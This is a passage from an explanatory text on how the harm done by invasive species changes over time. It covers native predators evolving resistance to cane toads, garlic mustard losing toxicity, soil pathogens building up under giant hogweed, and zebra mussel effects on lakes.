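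Researchers measured resistance by timing snakes as they swam around a circular pool before and after a non-lethal dose of toad poison. The 28 snakes from toad-free areas lost 29% of their speed on average. The 13 from areas that toads had occupied for 5 to 60 years lost significantly less, with a gap between the groups of about 1.1 standard deviations, based on the test statistic. Among those 13, the time since the toads' arrival accounted for about half of the variation in resistance.

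Phillips and Shine tested whether the snakes could have acquired this resistance during their own lives. They gave ten snakes four small doses of poison, five days apart, and gave ten others water. When they tested all the snakes four weeks later, the previously poisoned ones lost 42% of their speed and the others lost 24%. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that exposure had made the snakes more resistant.

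The evidence for evolution is therefore strong but indirect, because it depends on ruling out other explanations. The snakes came from places so far apart that they could have differed before the toads arrived, a problem shared by other comparisons between old and new invasions. The snakes' refusal to eat toads may also not be inherited. If toads killed every snake willing to eat them in each generation, the surviving adults would all refuse toads even if they did not pass the refusal on. Phillips and Shine thought this unlikely, partly because food preferences are strongly inherited in garter snakes. They also said the snakes might have evolved a better ability to learn rather than an inborn dislike of toads.

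Breeding experiments can settle the question more directly, and researchers have done one with the northern quoll, a small marsupial predator that often dies from eating toads. According to Pettit and colleagues, the offspring of quolls from toad-infested areas were less likely to eat toad flesh than those of quolls from toad-free areas. This shows that the aversion is partly inherited, at least in this species.

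A quick change in behaviour can also hold back a slower genetic one. Even a tiny genetic change can give a predator high resistance to toad poison, and many predators in the toad's native range have that resistance. Researchers looked for such a change in Australian monitor lizards and found none. Pettit and colleagues suggest that resistance doesn't benefit a lizard that never eats toads, so natural selection would not favour it.

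### How fast evolution can go

The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how much a trait will change in one generation:

R = h²S

*S*, the selection differential, is the average trait value of the individuals that breed minus the average of the whole population before selection. *h²*, the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on, and it lies between 0 and 1. *R*, the response, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

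Suppose resistance to a poison has a heritability of 0.3, and the snakes that survive to breed are on average 0.2 standard deviations more resistant than the population as a whole. The next generation will be, on average, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations more resistant than the last. At that rate, average resistance rises by one standard deviation in about 17 generations, which would make the average snake more resistant than about five in six of the original snakes. This takes about 50 years with a generation time of three years, as in black snakes. An insect with four generations a year could do it in just over four years.

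The real black snakes seem to have changed at a similar speed. If the whole difference is inherited, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations over at most 20 generations means a change of at least about 0.055 standard deviations per generation. Toads had been in Australia for fewer than 23 black snake generations when Phillips and Shine did their tests.

The evolutionary response depends on both heritability and the strength of selection. The keelback is already highly resistant, and Phillips, Brown and Shine (2004), in *Assessing the potential for an evolutionary response to rapid environmental change*, found that its resistance was highly heritable but that selection on it was weak. Its resistance should therefore change little, however much genetic variation there is.

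The equation can also be used to estimate how many snakes die as the population adapts. If a trait follows a bell curve, a selection differential of 0.2 standard deviations means that roughly the least resistant tenth of the population dies before breeding. If the least resistant half dies instead, the differential is about 0.8, and the same change takes about four generations instead of 17. In both cases the deaths add up to around twice the size of the population, assuming that births keep its numbers steady, so stronger selection mostly makes the deaths happen sooner. The actual number of deaths will be higher, because a large toad also kills some of the more resistant snakes, and those deaths don't help the population adapt.

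Natural selection can also act through failed reproduction, as when a stunted plant sets no seed. Either way, a native species that has evolved to withstand an invader has already been harmed by it. A later survey that finds resistant survivors will not include the individuals whose loss made the population resistant.

All of this assumes that heritability and selection stay constant, which they rarely do for long. Selection weakens as vulnerable individuals disappear, and the genetic variation it depends on can run low.

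### Evolution in insects and plants

An invader can also provide food for native species. The Australian soapberry bug, *Leptocoris tagalicus*, feeds by pushing its long mouthparts, or beak, through a fruit to reach the seeds. The balloon vine, an invasive climber from tropical America, has much larger fruits than the bug's native food plants, so bugs with short beaks are at a disadvantage on the vine.

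Carroll and colleagues, in *And the beak shall inherit* (2005), showed that the bugs had evolved in response to the vine. Strayer and colleagues report that female bugs' beaks had lengthened since the vine arrived in about 1965, and that bugs on the vine had longer beaks than those on native plants. The long-beaked bugs were also better at damaging the vine's seeds. That could eventually help to control the vine, but damaging more seeds may not reduce the number of vines.

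According to *Reticulate macro- and microevolution in an Australian soapberry bug*, Australian soapberry bugs have colonized four kinds of introduced balloon vine. They have evolved longer beaks on the three with large fruits, while beaks are shorter on the fourth, whose fruit does not inflate. The genes behind the longest beaks came from interbreeding between two distantly related races of the bug, each of which lives on a native plant and has a shorter beak. Without that older genetic variation, the longest beaks might not have evolved so soon.

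Plastic change can work against evolution as well as help it. Cenzer (2016), in *Natural selection and maladaptive plasticity counteract each other*, found such opposition in the American red-shouldered soapberry bug, which feeds on a different introduced plant. An animal's development responds to cues that were reliable in its ancestors' environment, but on a plant those ancestors never encountered, the same cues can produce poorly suited traits.

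Spotted knapweed, a Eurasian plant, forms almost pure stands in parts of western North America. Its roots release catechin, a chemical that may suppress neighbouring plants (an effect called allelopathy). Callaway, Ridenour and colleagues compared native plants that had survived heavy invasion with plants of the same species from uninvaded communities (*Natural selection for resistance to the allelopathic effects of invasive plants*, 2005). The survivors tolerated knapweed better, and in some of these species, plants grown from the survivors' seed did too.

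Growing the plants from seed makes the evidence more persuasive than a comparison of adults, because the seedlings had never been exposed to knapweed. It does not rule out other explanations, since a mother plant's condition can affect how well its seeds grow. Resistance passed to the next generation in only some of the species.

It is less certain exactly what the native plants have become resistant to. Catechin stops plants growing in laboratory experiments, but *No evidence for trade-offs* describes a dispute over whether it reaches toxic levels in real soil. Some researchers found effects at natural concentrations, while others found that soil rarely, if ever, contains enough. Thorpe, Thelen and colleagues, in *Root exudate is allelopathic in invaded community but not in native community*, tested catechin in the field and found that it suppressed plants in North America but not in knapweed's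 home range. This fits the idea that North American plants are more vulnerable to catechin because they are unused to it.

Some native plants have a chemical defence against knapweed. In *Oxalate contributes to the resistance of Gaillardia grandiflora and Lupinus sericeus*, Weir, Bais and colleagues found that a blanket flower and a lupine resist knapweed partly by producing oxalate. Natural selection could act on this defence, but the study does not show that selection has strengthened it since knapweed arrived.

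### Whether naivety fades across species

Researchers chose to study the examples so far because they expected a change. *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (2020), a meta-analysis by Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, is the broadest test of whether native prey generally become less naive. It combined studies of prey responses to introduced predators and found that naivety declined with the number of prey generations since the predator arrived. Prey took around 200 generations on average to show clear defensive behaviour. Marine and freshwater prey were naive overall, but land prey were not. Naivety was greatest where the community had no native predator in the same genus as the introduced one.

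Two hundred generations is a long time for most vertebrates. It would take 400 years for a fish that breeds at two years old and 600 years for an animal with the black snake's generation time. The black snakes changed in about 20 generations, perhaps because eating a single large toad usually kills them. A predator that catches only a few prey a year exerts weaker selection.

The average may overstate how reliably native species adapt. Naive species that die out soon after a predator arrives cannot appear in later studies. The species still present after 200 generations include some that adapted and some that were already wary enough to survive when the predator arrived.

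### Adapting before the population becomes too small

Evolutionary rescue happens when a population that is shrinking towards extinction adapts quickly enough to start growing again. Whether this happens depends heavily on how large the population was to begin with.

Suppose an invader cuts a native population to 60% of its size in the first generation. If adaptation raises that figure by five percentage points each generation, the population shrinks to 65% of its previous size in the second generation and to 70% in the third. It stops shrinking after eight generations, or after 16 if adaptation is half as fast. The table shows how far the population falls in each case.

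| Starting population | Lowest point with faster adaptation | Lowest point with slower adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,190 | 184 |
| 500 | 60 | 9 |

A population of nine could easily disappear through inbreeding or one bad season, even though each survivor is better adapted than its ancestors. The larger population loses the same proportion of its members but probably survives. Even with faster adaptation, it loses 88% of its members before it begins to grow. If it then grew by 20% a generation, it would need another 12 generations to return to 10,000.

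A small population is also less likely to contain the gene variants it needs to adapt. If one animal in a thousand carries a useful variant, a population of 10,000 will have about ten carriers, while a population of 500 has a 61% chance of having none. A severe crash also removes variation that the survivors might need later, so adaptation can slow down when the population most needs it.

Long-lived species take more years to evolve by a given amount because their generations are longer, and they must survive the invader for longer before they can pass on a defence. If an invader kills an extra 10% of a population each year, 90% of the animals survive a one-year generation, 73% a three-year one and 35% a ten-year one.

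*Predator behaviour and morphology mediates the impact of an invasive species* (2010) reports that natural selection was acting on death adders as cane toads arrived, but describes an adaptive response only as a possibility. Selection means only that some kinds of adder were dying more often than others, which does not guarantee that the population will adapt. According to *Evolution caused by cane toads*, by the research group Cane Toads in Oz, the toads have not driven any species to extinction so far, though they have greatly reduced the numbers of some predators.

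### When the trait changes but the population does not recover

The black snake studies measured the snakes' heads, food preferences and resistance to toad toxin, but not their numbers. Anecdotal reports describe massive declines after toads arrived, and Phillips and Shine's acknowledgements describe collecting the snakes as "a difficult undertaking in toad-exposed areas". It is reasonable to expect snakes that refuse toads to survive better, especially as Phillips and Shine (2005), in *The morphology, and hence impact, of an invasive species*, found that the toads were changing too. But the snakes' traits alone cannot show that their population has recovered.

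The two monitor species show that the trait can be a poor guide to how the population is doing. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted both species at 45 sites, using 15 hours of searches and eight baited cameras at each. Lace monitors were about as common at sites with toads as at sites without them, apart from an unexplained dip where toads had been present for an intermediate time. Yellow-spotted monitors were, on average, much scarcer at sites with toads, though they remained common at a few. Earlier studies had recorded declines of more than 90% in this species, and most sites showed no sign of recovery, even after up to 80 years with toads.

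Yellow-spotted monitors and lace monitors both refuse to eat toads in areas that toads have invaded, so a difference in that trait cannot explain why lace monitors recovered and yellow-spotted monitors did not. A shortage of generations cannot explain it either. Yellow-spotted monitors can breed at one year old and lace monitors at two, so yellow-spotted monitors have had more generations in which to adapt.

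Pettit and colleagues think food may be the reason. Their surveys found an average of 1.7 small mammals along the east coast but only 0.14 in the tropics, where cats, farming and changes in burning have probably caused mammals to decline. In the dry season, yellow-spotted monitors and toads also crowd around the same shrinking pools. The places where these lizards remain common tend to have other food, including turtle eggs on two stretches of coast and a commercial fish farm on the Adelaide River. The explanation is plausible, but the surveys also found few small mammals in parts of the north-west that toads have not reached, where yellow-spotted monitors are common. The team may have missed mammals that are abundant only in some years.

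Another possibility is that the aversion is less complete than the feeding trials suggest. In an earlier trial, one of ten yellow-spotted monitors from an area with toads ate a toad bait. In 2017 researchers photographed a yellow-spotted monitor carrying off a dead toad in a part of Queensland that toads had occupied for more than 50 years. If the lizards mostly learn the aversion rather than inherit it, each generation has to learn it again, and some young lizards will die doing so. The population would keep losing young lizards even though the adults at bait stations would all refuse toads.

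## How invaders lose their early advantages

An invader can also become less harmful without any change in the native species. Most of the evidence comes from invasive plants, which often start with advantages that may not last. Neighbouring plants may never have been exposed to the chemicals they release, and few insects or diseases may attack them. Some also alter the soil in ways that help their own growth. Strayer and colleagues expected evolution to make most invaders more harmful, so a plant that evolves to do less harm needs an explanation.

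### Why selection can turn against a useful trait

An invasive plant's neighbours are mostly other species at the front of an invasion, but mostly its own species in a dense stand several decades old. A trait that helps the plant at the front can waste resources in the older stand.

Suppose some plants of an invasive species release a chemical that stunts native plants but not their own kind. Making it uses up material that could have gone into seeds. Compared with a plant of the same species that makes none, such a plant gains or loses roughly

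change in seed output = b × p − c

*p* is the share of the plant's neighbours that are native, *b* is the gain in seeds when all its neighbours are native, and *c* is the loss in seeds from making the chemical. The table uses invented values of 20% for *b* and 5% for *c*.

| Share of neighbours that are native | Effect of making the chemical on seed output |
|---|---|
| 90% | +13% |
| 50% | +5% |
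| 25% | 0 |
| 10% | −3% |

Natural selection favours making the chemical while *p* is above *c* ÷ *b*, which is 25% here. As the invader kills off the natives, *p* falls below that level and making the chemical no longer gives a net advantage. Plants that make none of it may also benefit from ground their neighbours have cleared, which reduces the advantage further. But if natives return as production falls, *p* rises and selection favours the chemical again. The harm should therefore settle at a lower level rather than disappear.

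Lankau's *A chemical trait creates a genetic trade off* (2008) reports that black mustard plants whose genes made them good at competing with other species tended to be poor at competing with their own. The plants contain sinigrin, a compound that may suppress neighbours. The amount in a plant affected the seed output or survival of three other species growing nearby but had no effect on neighbouring black mustard. Lankau thought this trade-off could help both the competing species and the different genetic types of mustard to persist.

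Something similar happens in animals. Iacarella and colleagues cite research on birds that are highly aggressive when they first move into an area but quickly become less aggressive as competition with other species declines.

### Garlic mustard

Garlic mustard, *Alliaria petiolata*, reached the United States from Europe about 150 years ago and now forms dense patches in woodland. Most woodland plants depend on mycorrhizal fungi, which grow in and around their roots and supply them with water, nitrogen and phosphorus. Garlic mustard grows without these fungi. It releases glucosinolates, pungent compounds that kill many of the fungi and so weaken the native plants, according to the University of Illinois' *Over time, an invasive plant loses its toxic edge*.

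Lankau, Nuzzo and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary limits ameliorate the negative impact of an invasive plant*, tested whether garlic mustard makes less glucosinolate as its populations age. They used pressed, dated specimens spanning 140 years to estimate when the plant reached different parts of the eastern United States. They then collected seed at 44 locations and grew it in a greenhouse. Plants from populations more than 30 years old made less glucosinolate than those from populations less than 20 years old.

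Researchers measured the effect on native plants by growing garlic mustard in soil from native woodland, removing it, and planting native trees in the same soil. The trees did best where the garlic mustard had come from older populations. Across invasions spanning more than 50 years, the harm to three native species declined along with the plant's toxin levels.

Lankau and colleagues concluded that natural selection had reduced the toxin in older populations of garlic mustard. The plants all grew from seed in the same greenhouse, so differences in light or soil between the original sites can't easily explain the result. Genetic markers also showed no link between a population's age and its ancestry, so the oldest populations probably didn't descend from less toxic founders.

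Selection would have had to be strong, because 30 years is only about 15 generations for a plant that lives two years. Suppose that 90% of the plants in a new stand belong to a highly toxic strain and the rest to a mild one, and that both strains breed true. If the toxin reduces a plant's seed output by 3%, as in the last row of the table, 85% of the stand will still be highly toxic after 15 generations. That share would be 65% with a 10% reduction and 24% with a 20% reduction.

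Field evidence is consistent with the greenhouse result but weaker. A state programme surveyed plants at sites across Illinois in 1997–2001 and again in 2002–2007. Where garlic mustard had been present longest, its cover was growing more slowly and native woody plants were increasing faster. However, any plant spreads more slowly once it has filled most of the suitable ground, whether or not it has evolved. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* also reports that soil microbe diversity was low at newly invaded sites and back to normal at older ones.

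The greenhouse experiment found a fall in per capita effect, one of the three factors in the impact formula (range × abundance × per capita effect). Abundance seems to have fallen too, at least in some places. *Residence time determines invasiveness and performance of garlic mustard* (Blossey, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2020) documented declines in the plant at permanent monitoring sites. Natives at the oldest sites may therefore face fewer garlic mustard plants, each with a weaker effect.

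Native plants have changed too. The University of Georgia's *Study provides first evidence of coevolution between invasive, native species* reports that some populations of clearweed, a small woodland herb, have evolved resistance to garlic mustard, and that garlic mustard appears to have evolved in response. If so, garlic mustard's toxicity could rise again where native plants have become hard to suppress.

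### Doubts about the toxin

*Glucosinolates are probably not novel weapons that promote invasion by Alliaria petiolata* (Colautti, 2025) rejects the chemical explanation for garlic mustard's early advantage. That explanation relied partly on an earlier experiment in which a single garlic mustard seedling in a small pot stopped mycorrhizal fungi from germinating and cut the growth of young sugar maples by more than 75%. Colautti's team accepted that result at first and hoped to find the genes responsible. They grew garlic mustard from 22 North American seed collections in a greenhouse and in the field, and compared how well it competed with its own species and with others.

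Maples grew well in pots with live garlic mustard. Glucosinolate levels in garlic mustard depended heavily on growing conditions and were higher in plants with more chlorophyll. Families of garlic mustard that produced more glucosinolates and less chlorophyll were weaker competitors against both garlic mustard and another species. Colautti concluded that the compounds mainly protect the plant from being eaten.

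The result for competition is the most damaging to the theory. If glucosinolates don't help garlic mustard against other species, *b* in the formula above is zero or less. Selection should then work against the compounds at the invasion front as well as in old stands, and the change of neighbours would not explain the decline. *Data and reproducible code for Honor et al*, the archive for this research, lists two further obstacles to evolution: the toxin varies little between genetic families, and each plant can adjust its own production. By the breeder's equation, a trait with so little heritable variation should hardly evolve, which is hard to reconcile with the differences Lankau and colleagues found among 44 populations.

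Other evidence on the toxin is mixed. The review *Where Is Garlic Mustard?* reports that extracts of the plant's leaves and shoots inhibit the seeds of some plant families more than others, and that root extracts have less effect. Plants that don't use mycorrhizal fungi suffer less, as expected if the toxin works by killing fungi. But an extract may contain far more of a compound than a living plant releases into the soil. Many researchers still accept the older account. *Sabotage in the understory* (Perkowski, 2026) states in its introduction that the plant's establishment is "largely attributed" to the antimicrobial compounds it releases.

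The maples in Colautti's experiment raise a more basic doubt. If garlic mustard never harmed them, there was no harm to decline. The soils or the fungi in them may have differed between the experiments. Repeating the 2009 soil test with old and young populations side by side would help settle this. For now, garlic mustard is reasonable evidence that an invader's per capita effect can fall, but the usual explanation for the fall is in serious doubt.

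### Invaders that evolve to compete harder

A rival hypothesis, the evolution of increased competitive ability, predicts that invaders become more harmful as they evolve. A plant that has left its specialized insects behind no longer needs defences against them, so selection should favour individuals that put those resources into growth and seeds instead. Tallow trees in America fit the hypothesis well, since they grow faster and have weaker defences than those in their native range.

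Other tests have had mixed results. *No evidence for trade-offs* cites some experiments that found more vigour, less defence or both, as predicted, and others that found no change. In its own study of spotted knapweed, American plants competed better than European ones but were also better defended, so they had not gained their vigour by giving up defence. It also describes the opposite hypothesis, that invaders evolve to compete less. If competition is milder in the new range and competitive traits otherwise reduce fitness, selection should reduce those traits.

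Goldenrod, a North American plant, seems to have become more toxic to its neighbours where it is invasive. *Evolution of "invasion syndrome" in invasive goldenrod* compared several traits of plants from the native and invaded ranges, and found a clear difference only in polyacetylenes, chemicals that suppress neighbouring plants. Native plants that have never been exposed to these chemicals may be especially sensitive to them, so goldenrod would benefit more from producing them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the garlic mustard study, which compared old and young populations within the invaded range. A plant could become more toxic soon after it arrives and less toxic once it has crowded out its neighbours.

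The broadest evidence on older populations comes from *Effect of residence time on trait evolution in invasive plants* (2024), in which Gruntman and Segev combined studies of how invaders' traits vary with the age of the invasion. They found larger plants in older populations and suggest that more intense competition with members of their own species may be the reason. Crowding could therefore help native plants by removing the benefit to invaders of producing a toxin, but harm them by favouring tall invaders that shade them out. Gruntman and Segev warn that invaders' dominance might therefore not fade with time.

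Invaders from older sites are larger than those from newer sites, but they did slightly less harm to native growth in the pooled competition experiments. It isn't clear why. Size and toxicity may change at different speeds, so that the balance between them depends on the species and how long it has been present.

### Enemy release and its reversal

Enemy release is an invader's escape from the insects, parasites and diseases that limit it at home. The escape is rarely complete, because an invading plant usually meets some generalists, which eat many kinds of plant. *Specialist reassociation and residence time modulate the evolution of defense* (2024) describes the shifting defence hypothesis, which predicts that the plant will become less resistant to the specialists it left behind, more resistant to generalists, and better able to tolerate damage.

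Release can also end. An old enemy may arrive later from the invader's home range, or a local one may adapt to the new host. Microbes that attack the plant can also build up in the soil beneath it. That last change is a form of plant-soil feedback, the effect on a plant's growth of changes that it, or earlier plants of its species, made in the soil. Ecologists can measure it with the same kind of log ratio as in the competition experiments:

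feedback = ln(growth in soil from its own stands) − ln(growth in soil from other plants' stands)

If an invader grows to 90 grams in its own soil and 100 grams in soil from native grassland, the feedback is −0.11. If it later reaches only 60 grams in its own soil, the feedback is −0.51. Dostál explains in *Coexistence of competitors mediated by plant soil feedbacks* that negative feedback becomes stronger as a species becomes more common. It harms dominant plants most and largely spares scarce ones, so it tends to prevent any single species from taking over.

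#### Giant hogweed in Czech grassland

Giant hogweed, *Heracleum mantegazzianum*, is a very tall herb from the Caucasus whose broad leaves shade the plants beneath. Dostál and colleagues (2013) surveyed 24 grasslands in the western Czech Republic that hogweed had invaded between 11 and 48 years earlier. Sites invaded for less than 30 years had far fewer native species than uninvaded grassland, and native plants also grew less early in an invasion. The number of native species and their growth both tended to recover after about 30 years.

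Hogweed cover fell throughout the period in which the native plants recovered. This kind of survey can't show why the hogweed declined, because farmers may have mowed or grazed the older sites differently.

The team therefore tested the soil by growing hogweed in a shared garden and adding small amounts of soil from grasslands invaded at different times. With soil from the older invasions, fewer hogweeds survived, and the survivors were smaller and competed less well with other plants. The pattern disappeared when the soil was sterile.

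Sterilizing soil kills the organisms in it but leaves most of the minerals. If the older sites had only run short of nutrients, hogweed should have done worse in their soil even after sterilization. Something living in the soil must have been responsible, most likely pathogens, though the experiment did not identify them. The older sites might have contained more harmful microbes even before hogweed arrived, but that would explain the result only if it were true of those sites as a group.

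Dostál suggests that hogweed did so much damage early on because it overwhelmed its neighbours much faster than its pathogens could build up. Its abundance and per capita effect both seem to have fallen later, since the plants became scarcer in the field and competed less strongly in the garden. Nobody has measured how much each decline contributed to the natives' recovery.

#### How general the pattern is

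Evidence from New Zealand suggests that hogweed is not unusual. Diez and colleagues reported in 2010 that soil feedback there was more negative for non-native plants that had been in the country longer. The study compared different species, so the older arrivals may always have been more vulnerable to soil pathogens. Negative feedback reduces an invader's growth and should therefore reduce its abundance. Consistent with this, Speek and colleagues found that non-native plants become less dominant locally over time. Neither result shows that native plants recover.

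The 2026 synthesis by Sheppard and colleagues is a reason for caution, because native communities took about 200 years to recover their resistance, whereas hogweed lost its dominance in 30 years. Brendel, Schurr and Sheppard (2023), in *Alien plant fitness is limited by functional trade‐offs*, likewise concluded that trade-offs among the plants' own traits mattered more than any long-term increase in competition from natives.

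Part of the difference may be that the hogweed study used residence time at the site, while Sheppard and colleagues used residence time in the region. Pathogens can build up under a dense stand within decades, but native competitors and plant-eating animals would have to adapt across a much larger area. A new patch may therefore have few pathogens even where the species has been in the region for a century, and the harm will shift to new patches as long as the invader keeps founding them.

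### Japanese stiltgrass

Japanese stiltgrass (*Microstegium vimineum*) is an annual grass that has spread through forests in the eastern United States. Leaf-blight fungi infect it there and can reduce its growth and seed production, so ecologists often cite it as an invader that is accumulating enemies. A long experiment confirmed that populations of the grass can collapse, but did not determine what role disease plays.

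In *Impacts of a non-native grass invasion decline with succession* (2014), Flory, Bauer and colleagues set up plots with native trees and herbs, sowed or planted stiltgrass in half of them, and followed all the plots for eight years. This design avoids the main weakness of a chronosequence, because the researchers chose which plots to invade and the uninvaded plots had the same weather.

For the first three years, stiltgrass made up more than 65% of the plant mass in the invaded plots. Native herbs there had 46–64% less mass and nearly 40% lower diversity than in the uninvaded plots, and fewer tree seedlings established themselves. Stiltgrass began to decline rapidly in the fourth year. By the eighth, it made up less than 1% of the plant mass, and the mass of native herbs no longer differed between the two sets of plots.

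Flory and colleagues attribute the collapse to succession, the gradual change in vegetation as trees and other long-lived plants take over open ground. Their results suggest that shade was not the only cause. After the fifth year, they burned part of each plot in two successive springs. The fires thinned the trees and let in more light, but stiltgrass still fell below 1% in the burned areas. The fires may have come too late to stop a decline already under way, and the extra light also helped native herbs that compete with the grass. Disease could also have contributed, and comparing plots with and without fungicide would test this more directly.

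Native herbs recovered because stiltgrass abundance had fallen almost to zero. The experiment does not show whether each remaining stiltgrass plant did less harm. Some damage outlasted the grass. At the end of the experiment, tree density was 64% lower in plots exposed to both stiltgrass and fire, so a brief invasion may affect a forest for decades if it kills a generation of young trees.

### Wild parsnip and the return of an old enemy

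An invader can rebuild its defences when an enemy from its native range arrives. Wild parsnip, a European plant that has spread across North America, at first escaped the parsnip webworm, an insect that specializes in eating it, but the webworm arrived later. Zangerl and Berenbaum measured defensive chemicals in dried museum specimens of the plant collected at different dates. According to a summary by Strayer and colleagues, the plant's defences declined after it escaped the webworm and increased once the two met again.

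Museum specimens show how the same species changed over time, so researchers don't have to compare old invasions with young ones elsewhere. Defensive chemicals may break down in storage, which would make the oldest plants look less well defended than they were. That could exaggerate the later rise in defences, but it can't explain the earlier fall.

Other invaders seem to follow the same course. *Evolution of plant defences along an invasion chronosequence* describes a temporary loss of defence in Himalayan balsam. *Reassociation of specialist herbivores with an invasive plant selects for reduced allocation* (2025) reports that common ragweed plants from populations that specialist insects had rejoined contained more tannins in their leaves and less fatty acid in their roots. Mycorrhizal fungi feed on fatty acids from their host, so the plants appear to have renewed their defences by supporting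 their fungal partners less.

These changes matter for biological control, in which people release an invader's old enemies. The insects may sharply reduce the invader's abundance at first, until selection leaves mostly well-defended plants and its numbers recover. The renewed defences might also make each plant a weaker competitor, if they divert resources from growth. The parsnip specimens show that a trait changed, but not whether parsnip became more or less abundant or how much it harmed native plants.

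### Nitrogen in Hawaiian soil

An invader can also lose an advantage it created for itself. In Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, African grasses, mainly *Melinis minutiflora*, had sped up nitrogen mineralization, the process that turns nitrogen in dead organic matter into forms plants can use. The extra nitrogen helped the grasses, which maintained the supply.

D'Antonio had measured the grasses' effect on nitrogen mineralization in the 1990s. *Impacts of plant invasions become less robust over time* (Cohen 2013) describes how Yelenik and D'Antonio returned to the same permanently marked sites and found the grasses dying back. Over 17 years the rate of nitrogen mineralization had halved, returning to its level before the invasion, so the grasses must have roughly doubled it at first.

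The team measured the soil in only two periods, the mid-1990s and 2010–2012. Rainfall was similar in both and did not account for the differences in mineralization. Laboratory tests at constant moisture also gave results similar to the recent field measurements. The decline is therefore probably real rather than a result of different rainfall, though measurements from two periods can't show when it began or whether it was steady.

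The grasses covered less ground, and their per capita effect on nitrogen must also have fallen. If each remaining patch had still enriched the soil as much as before, the rate would have stayed somewhat above its original level. This result fits the synthesis that the University of Bern describes, in which effects on soil generally weakened.

The native plants did not return on their own. To find out why, Yelenik and D'Antonio planted seedlings of seven native and non-native woody species. They added nitrogen to imitate the early invasion and reduced competition from the grass to imitate its later stage. Five of the species grew and survived better with either treatment. The decline of the grasses brought these seedlings little overall benefit, because competition weakened but the nitrogen supply also fell.

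The exceptions were koa, a native tree, and *Morella faya*, an invasive tree from the Canary Islands. Both host bacteria that take nitrogen from the air, so they depend less on nitrogen in the soil and did much better under the later conditions. But koa is sparse in the area and spreads slowly, while *Morella faya* grows faster, has seeds that birds carry, and was already spreading into the area. Yelenik suggested planting natives as soon as an invader starts to thin out, when restoring them may be cheapest.

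Without such planting, even the soil's recovery may not last. Nitrogen declined along with the grasses, but it could rise again under *Morella faya*, the tree that is replacing them. Strayer and colleagues list this species, under its older name *Myrica faya*, among the invaders that have altered nitrogen cycling on Hawaiian lava flows.

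## How the invaded community changes its membership

An invader's effect on a community can shrink even if neither the invader nor any native species changes. The species it harms most become scarce, those it hardly affects multiply, and the community starts to look less damaged. Ecologists use the term "community reassembly" for such changes in species' presence and abundance after an invader arrives. Reassembly can happen alongside evolution within species but does not depend on it.

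Suppose a lake has enough phosphorus for 100 tonnes of algae. Before an invasion, 90 tonnes are edible species and 10 are a species that mussels can't eat. Mussels arrive and keep the edible algae down to 20 tonnes. The inedible species now has more phosphorus and light than it needs, and grows by half each year.

| Year after the mussels arrive | Edible algae (tonnes) | Inedible algae (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
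|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 43 |
| 5 | 20 | 51 | 71 |

By year 5 the lake is missing 29 tonnes of algae instead of 70, though it has as many mussels as before and each filters as much water. The per capita effect has more than halved for total algae but hasn't changed for edible algae.

A resistant species can replace a vulnerable one only if it is already present or able to reach the lake, and if it lives on the same resources. The invader must also leave it alone, which is less likely when the invader eats almost anything.

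### Zebra mussels in shallow lakes

Zebra mussels filter phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae) from the water. In *Time Scales of Ecosystem Impacts and Recovery Under Individual and Serial Invasions*, Karatayev, Rudstam and colleagues (2023) tracked the effects in seven shallow lakes. The closely related quagga mussel later invaded four of them. Most of the lakes had records from 6 to 15 years before zebra mussels arrived and 20 to 37 years after. The last two columns of the table give the estimated share of each lake's water that the mussels could filter in a day at 20 °C.

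| Lake | Zebra mussels | Quagga mussels | Filtered daily, zebra period | Filtered daily, quagga period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukomskoe, Belarus | 1972 | None | 4% | – |
| Myastro, Belarus | 1984 | None | 7% | – |
| Naroch, Belarus | 1989 | None | 1.2% | – |
| Oneida, New York | 1991 | 2005 | 11% | 17% |
| Veluwe, Netherlands | 1995 | 2009 | 40% | 77% |
| Eem, Netherlands | 1995 | 2009 | 66% | 429% |
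| Balaton (eastern basin), Hungary | 1930s | 2008 | 8% | 34% |

The team tracked seven features of each lake: water clarity, phosphorus, chlorophyll (the green pigment in algae), the mass of phytoplankton, the mass of the tiny animals called zooplankton, the mass of bottom-living invertebrates other than molluscs, and the area covered by larger water plants. Because the lakes differ so much, they converted each yearly value to a standard score:

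z = (value that year − the lake's average) ÷ the lake's standard deviation

A score of −1 then means an unusually low year for that lake, whether it is normally murky or clear. The team aligned the lakes by years since zebra mussels arrived and fitted one smooth curve to each feature. Year 10 is 1982 in Lukomskoe, 1999 in Naroch and 2005 in the Dutch lakes, so a hot summer or a new pollution law should not affect all the lakes at the same point on the curve. They left Balaton out of this part because monitoring there began 69 years after zebra mussels arrived.

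The changes were strongest 5 to 10 years after the invasion. By then, phosphorus, chlorophyll, phytoplankton and zooplankton had fallen, the water had cleared, and water plants and bottom-living animals had increased. In the three Belarusian lakes, which had no quagga mussels, phytoplankton later regained about half of what it had lost and zooplankton about 30%, while the water lost about 15% of the clarity it had gained.

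In Naroch and Oneida, the mussels' total mass levelled off within three years, well before their effects peaked. In Lukomskoe it rose and then partly declined. Across the lakes, the team found no decline in mussel mass between years 5 and 15, when the effects were weakening. If that is right, each tonne of mussels affected the plankton less than before.

The mussel records are too sparse to settle this, and a fall in mussel numbers could easily have gone unnoticed. According to *Time scales of ecosystem impacts and recovery under individual and serial invasions* (2022), the archive of the study's data, no figures exist for the mussels of Lukomskoe between 1978 and 1989, years 7 to 16 of the invasion. In Myastro, the surveys began only in the ninth year.

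Karatayev and colleagues proposed several explanations for the recovery but did not test them directly. The mussel population may have come to consist mostly of large, old animals, which filter less water per gram than young ones. Native predators may have learned to eat mussels. Or phytoplankton species that float out of the mussels' reach or are too big for them to eat may have replaced the edible ones. The team thought the first two explanations more likely, since ageing and predation could plausibly occur on a similar schedule in different lakes, and called for new studies of the phytoplankton.

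One hint of reassembly comes from the team's own data on the three Belarusian lakes, where phytoplankton mass rose again but chlorophyll did not. The later algae therefore contained less chlorophyll per gram. The team took this to mean that different species had become common, perhaps ones suited to brighter water. But a single species can also make less chlorophyll when it gets more light, and a species that does well in bright water isn't necessarily one that mussels avoid.

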